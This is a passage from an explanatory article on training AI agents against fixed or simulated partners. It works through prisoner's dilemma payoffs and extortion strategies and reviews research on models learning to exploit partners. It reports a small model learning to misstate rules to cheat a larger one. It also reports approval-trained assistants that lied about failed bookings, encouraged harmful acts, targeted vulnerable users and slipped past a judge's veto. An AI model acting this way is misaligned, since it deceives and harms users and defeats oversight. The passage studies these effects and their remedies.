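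That single trial is still the best evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones, and it tested very small assistants on short writing tasks in English. Longer training could also make a frozen simulator less reliable. As the assistant changes, it writes replies unlike any in the simulator's data, and the simulator, like Hu and colleagues' Hanabi clone, may respond in ways no person would.

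Suh and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new human conversations and retraining the simulator on them, or starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a turn or two. Errors have fewer turns to build up in short simulations, but the simulations may end before a clarifying question has had time to help.

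## When does training against a fixed partner teach exploitation?

More human data can make a simulated partner more accurate, but a learner can still exploit that partner. If an agent earns reward by getting what it wants, training with a perfect model of someone who always yields is ideal practice for exploiting that person.

In a common-payoff game, the learner risks fitting quirks of the partner model that real people do not share. In Hanabi, for example, it may learn odd moves that a clone of human players happens to answer well. When the learner then plays those moves with a person, both players lose the same reward. Better data helps because a more accurate model has fewer false quirks to fit.

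In a mixed-motive game, the learner can exploit its partner by gaining in ways that leave the partner worse off. A more accurate human model may do harm in such a game, because a strategy that exploits the model is then more likely to work on people. It isn't always clear whether a learner is exploiting its partner. The Overcooked learner that left the hard work to its human model earned the same reward as its partner, so it exploited the model only if the partner's extra effort counts as a loss that the reward doesn't include.

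### What the partner's policy rewards

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learner's best response depends on its partner. Suppose each player earns 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. If the partner always cooperates, the learner earns 5 a round by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so its best response is to defect every time. This reduces the partner's reward from 3 to 0 a round.

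Tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's last move, makes defection more expensive. Since the learner faces only two situations, it has only three plans worth comparing. If each round counts for $\delta$ of the one before, their totals are

$$\text{cooperate: } \frac{3}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{alternate: } \frac{5}{1-\delta^2}, \qquad \text{defect: } 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

An alternating learner earns 5 and 0 in turn.

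| $\delta$ | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.21 | 5.25 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 7.81 | 6.50 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 26.32 | 14.00 |

Cooperation beats constant defection when $\delta > 1/2$, but it beats alternating only when $3(1+\delta) > 5$, or $\delta > 2/3$. A $\delta$ of 2/3 is equivalent to a one-in-three chance that the game ends after each round, so cooperation beats both when the expected number of rounds is more than three.

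The learning algorithm and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so the partner's policy determines whether training produces a cooperator or a defector. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) therefore recommends tit-for-tat partly for the incentives it creates, and constructs a version for games in which cooperating takes more than one move.

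Putting some reciprocating partners in the pool may not be enough to prevent exploitation. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and the pool mixes tit-for-tat with partners that always cooperate. The learner can't see which type it has, but it can find out by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second. If its partner retaliates in the second round, the learner cooperates from then on. If not, it defects for good. Compared with steady cooperation, this strategy scores 0.7 points less with tit-for-tat (29.3 instead of 30) and 18.2 points more with an unconditional cooperator (48.2 instead of 30). It scores higher on average if more than one partner in 27 always cooperates.

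### A small model that cheats a larger one

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of training with language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In their main game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players each send one message, then simultaneously propose how many coins to keep. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the proposals.

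If both players are honest, they give all the coins to whoever values them more. Each player can expect to be that person half the time, so each averages 50 a round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

The learner was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on its own reward. Its partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, frozen and set to low reasoning effort. The learner did badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to win at its partner's expense, and the gap kept growing.

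One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors and its partner had rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a published example, its reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not whether the claim was true. Another learner came to exploit a frozen GPT-5 nano in much the same way after about 150 steps, though Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

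Both partners were small or limited to brief reasoning, and both are much less capable than current models, which may not believe a false claim about rock-paper-scissors. How the learner found the trick is of more general interest. It was not told to deceive, but it tried many messages, and the ones that worked kept working because a frozen partner does not learn from one game to the next that it has been cheated. The game revealed hands and proposals after every round, so GPT-OSS-120B could have retaliated within a game, but it evidently did not retaliate enough to make cheating unprofitable.

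### The same training with a partner that reciprocates

Piche and colleagues then built a partner that does retaliate. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method for small networks, to language models. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that the player's reward from that point on was higher than in other runs of the same game. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the other player. With $A_t^1$ for the agent's own advantage at turn $t$ and $A_t^2$ for its partner's, the move gets the credit

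$$C_t = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\,A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term and $\gamma$ how quickly earlier turns fade. The sum measures how well the agent has done so far in the game.

Suppose the agent loses 1 and its partner gains 1.5 when the agent gives up some coins, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the game has gone well for the agent and the sum is 2, the credit is −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.7, so training makes the generous move more likely. If the game has gone badly and the sum is −2, the credit is −3.7, so training makes the move less likely. The agent learns to be generous when it has been doing well and to withhold coins otherwise, much like tit-for-tat.

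They trained these agents in self-play, with an earlier version as the opponent in about half the games. They then froze the agents and trained ordinary learners against them in the same game, with the same selfish reward as before. This time the learners came to cooperate, because no other strategy earned them more.

The next table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents learned by ordinary self-play on their own reward, and the unconditional cooperators learned to maximise the two players' combined reward.

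| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

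The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners, but they took more than their share from unconditional cooperators. Some of this comes from two of the eight training runs, which failed and produced greedy agents. If those two agents treated cooperators as the greedy partners did, the other six split the reward with cooperators about equally. In a second game, where players divide several kinds of item without talking, the agents earned 134.0 to the cooperators' 102.7. The same rough correction only narrows that gap to about 131 to 114.

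A learner trained against one of the two greedy agents would have had no reason to cooperate, so a designer has to check the reciprocating partner before relying on it. The method may also be hard to transfer to other models. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo3 7B with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model's messages became malformed. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two coin and item games.

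### Extortion

Tit-for-tat gives a partner a reason to cooperate and shares the gains fairly, but a strategy can do the first without the second. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that make cooperation the partner's best response while keeping most of the gains for the player using them.

An extortionate strategy needs to remember only the last round. In one of their examples, the extortioner cooperates with these probabilities:

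- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if it cooperated and its partner defected
- 7/26 if it defected and its partner cooperated
- 0 if both defected

A partner who always defects soon ends up in permanent mutual defection and earns 1 a round. A partner who always cooperates does better, although the extortioner still defects in 4 rounds out of 11. The partner then averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. No other way of playing earns the partner more in the long run, and a longer memory does not help. The reason is that the strategy ties the two average scores together, whatever the partner does:

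$$s_{\text{extortioner}} - 1 = \chi\,(s_{\text{partner}} - 1).$$

Here $\chi$ is the extortion factor, which is 3 in the example. For every point the partner gains above the mutual-defection payoff, the extortioner gains three. When $\chi = 1$, the two scores are equal, and tit-for-tat is one strategy of this kind. When $\chi$ is very large, the partner can barely earn more than 1 and has little reason to cooperate, which limits how large a $\chi$ the extortioner can profitably use.

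Press and Dyson point out that a partner who simply adjusts its play to raise its own score will give in to an extortioner. Its only alternative is to refuse, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner relents. Because a fixed extortioner never relents, an agent trained as a best response to one would learn to accept an unfair share. Training against a fixed partner can therefore also produce an agent that others exploit.

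People sometimes give in too. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants played against fixed computer strategies, some extortionate and some generous. The extortionate ones earned more than the generous ones if the game was long enough and the participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people resist less when they think resistance cannot change how the other player behaves. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation, but this requires the extortioner to still be able to learn.

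Steering a team towards a better routine, as some cooking agents do, can leave both players better off. Extortion also changes what the partner does, but the partner ends up with less than it would get from fair cooperation.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Extortion works on any partner that adapts to raise its own score, including a learning algorithm. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could watch a partner learn over many games. The partner's policy changed but its learning rule did not, so the agent again faced a single-agent problem. Its best strategy was to steer the partner's learning towards cooperation and then exploit the partner. When two such agents played each other, each made the other more cooperative.

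Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got the same effect with a simpler set-up. They used a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the other player scores −1. Each learner has a recurrent memory and plays half its games with another learner and half with a fixed partner drawn at random. A fixed partner's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner is not told which kind of partner it has.

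Weis and colleagues took the process apart by running its stages separately:

1. They trained an agent only with the random fixed partners. It learned to work out during a game how its partner behaved and to switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The frozen agent's policy no longer changed between games, but it still adapted within each game, and the new agent learned to extort it.
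3. They let two of these extortioners train against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the cooperation across games.

In the second stage, the extortioner earned about 1.25 a round with a standard learning algorithm called A2C, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With the paper's own algorithm, which plans using a learned model of the game, it earned only about 0.9, which was more than its partner got but less than each would have earned by cooperating. In the third stage, the A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later collapsed into mutual defection.

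With the half-and-half mix, learners trained by either algorithm came to cooperate with each other. Two further experiments show that this depended on having to identify the partner. The learners ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed partners, and also when they kept the fixed partners but told each learner at the start who it was playing. An informed learner can use one policy for fixed partners and another for fellow learners, so it never needs to adapt during a game, and no partner can extort it into cooperating.

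Early in training, the learners defected heavily once they had recognised a fixed partner that did not play like tit-for-tat. The payoffs explain why. Defecting always gains the learner 1 immediately, and a cooperative move from the partner is always worth 2 to the learner, so cooperating is the better choice only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than a half. Suppose a partner looks only at the learner's last move, and its chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are both drawn at random. One in eight such partners meets this condition. The partners in the experiment also took their own last move into account, but most of them probably rewarded defection too.

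So playing with the fixed partners in this pool taught the learners to adapt, and mostly to exploit. They learned to cooperate in the other half of the games, where the partner could resist exploitation.

### Assistants trained for approval

A chat user is often in a weaker position than a player in these games, because she may not know that there is anything to retaliate against. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what an assistant learns when its reward is the user's approval, such as a thumbs-up. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training, and repeated three steps:

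1. The assistant talks to simulated users, played by a language model that does not change during training.
2. The simulated users rate its replies.
3. Training makes the replies with especially good ratings more likely and those with especially bad ratings less likely.

In one setting the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, rated encouragement highly, and the assistant learned to encourage them. In other settings it learned to leave out the risks of a harmful choice, or to agree with extreme political opinions. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. The harmful behaviour also increased in larger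 models of another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward good advice and left a minority who could be won over by harmful replies. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful replies, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This still happened when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

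The prisoner's dilemma example helps explain why such a small minority is enough. There the learner had to risk a defection to find out who would retaliate, which was worthwhile if more than one partner in 27 would not retaliate. Here the assistant can read the signs before it replies, so it can identify a vulnerable user without taking such a risk. In principle, training favors targeting such users however few there are, as long as it samples them often enough.

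Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this in two ways. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. They tested four versions of the veto, including one with written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that used vetoed replies as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the veto stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was less likely to notice this, and a user probably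 would be too.

Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem. The trained assistants often scored about the same as the original model on tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. With 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety examples improved the therapy assistant's scores but left its harmful behaviour largely in place. A test that includes no vulnerable users is unlikely to detect behaviour aimed only at them.

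The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made some users reward harm, and they call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. Conversations had at most two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable. The experiments show that this kind of training teaches an assistant to find and exploit such users when they exist, but not how many real users would reward an assistant for harming them.

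### From simulated audiences to people

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether gains with a simulated audience carry over to people. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the model learned from the winner. In a second method, it also learned to predict what the personas thought of each version. GPT-4o checked the models' writing for falsehoods and other harm.

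The trained models usually won more often, and in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, the harm became more frequent. On social media, one model's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, a relative increase of 189 per cent but an absolute increase of 3.1 percentage points. The other model's rate fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent with the same method, although its posts also became more popular, so winning over an audience does not always require more deception.

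El and Zou then showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by a trained model and one by its untrained version. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), significantly more than half. This is good evidence that persuasion learned from a fixed simulated audience transfers to real people. It is weak evidence that learned deception also transfers, because false claims rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of this model's pitches and so can account for little of the gain.

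Tests of whether models manipulate people are becoming more thorough. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether these change what people believe and do. Some of the decisions had real stakes. Both measures matter for assistants trained on approval, because a model may use such tactics often with little effect, or rarely but on the people they affect.

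### Remedies

A designer who controls the training partners can use ones that reciprocate. If cheating brings retaliation, a learner that gives later rounds enough weight will cooperate. But it cooperates because defection lowers its total reward, and it has learned nothing about partners who never retaliate. Reciprocation also requires the partner to notice the harm. The user in the booking task cannot punish the agent for lying about an error she never sees, and a successfully manipulated user may be grateful. A simulated user could find out later and lower the agent's rating, but training would then have to follow each user for much longer than one or two exchanges.

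Training with a mixed pool of fixed and learning partners removes the need to design a reciprocating partner by hand. The evidence comes from one two-player game and very small networks, and some of the separate runs between extortioners fell back into defection. The method also worked only when learners did not know who they were playing, but a deployed agent often does. If it can tell from the first message whether it is dealing with a customer or another company's agent, it may learn to cooperate only with the other agent.

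The most direct remedy is to include the partner's welfare in the learner's reward. Suppose the learner earns its own payoff plus $w$ times its partner's, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With a partner that always cooperates, cooperating is worth $3 + 3w$ and defecting 5, so the learner cooperates once $w$ reaches 2/3. With a partner that always defects, cooperating is worth $5w$ and defecting $1 + w$, so the learner cooperates once $w$ reaches 1/4. Any weight high enough to stop the learner from exploiting an unconditional cooperator therefore also makes it cooperate with an unconditional defector. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on combined reward had this weakness, earning 17.5 against a greedy partner's 50.6.

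Being too generous may be an acceptable fault in an assistant meant to serve its user. The harder problem is measuring the user's welfare. In the coin game, the program records exactly what each player earned. With a person, the designer has to rely on a substitute, such as the user's approval or a judge's opinion, and the assistant will learn to raise that substitute. Williams and colleagues tried to protect the user by giving a judge a veto, which failed where the judge could not recognise the harm. Information the assistant cannot influence, such as an airline's record of whether the ticket exists, would make a better reward, but few of the things people ask assistants for leave such a record.
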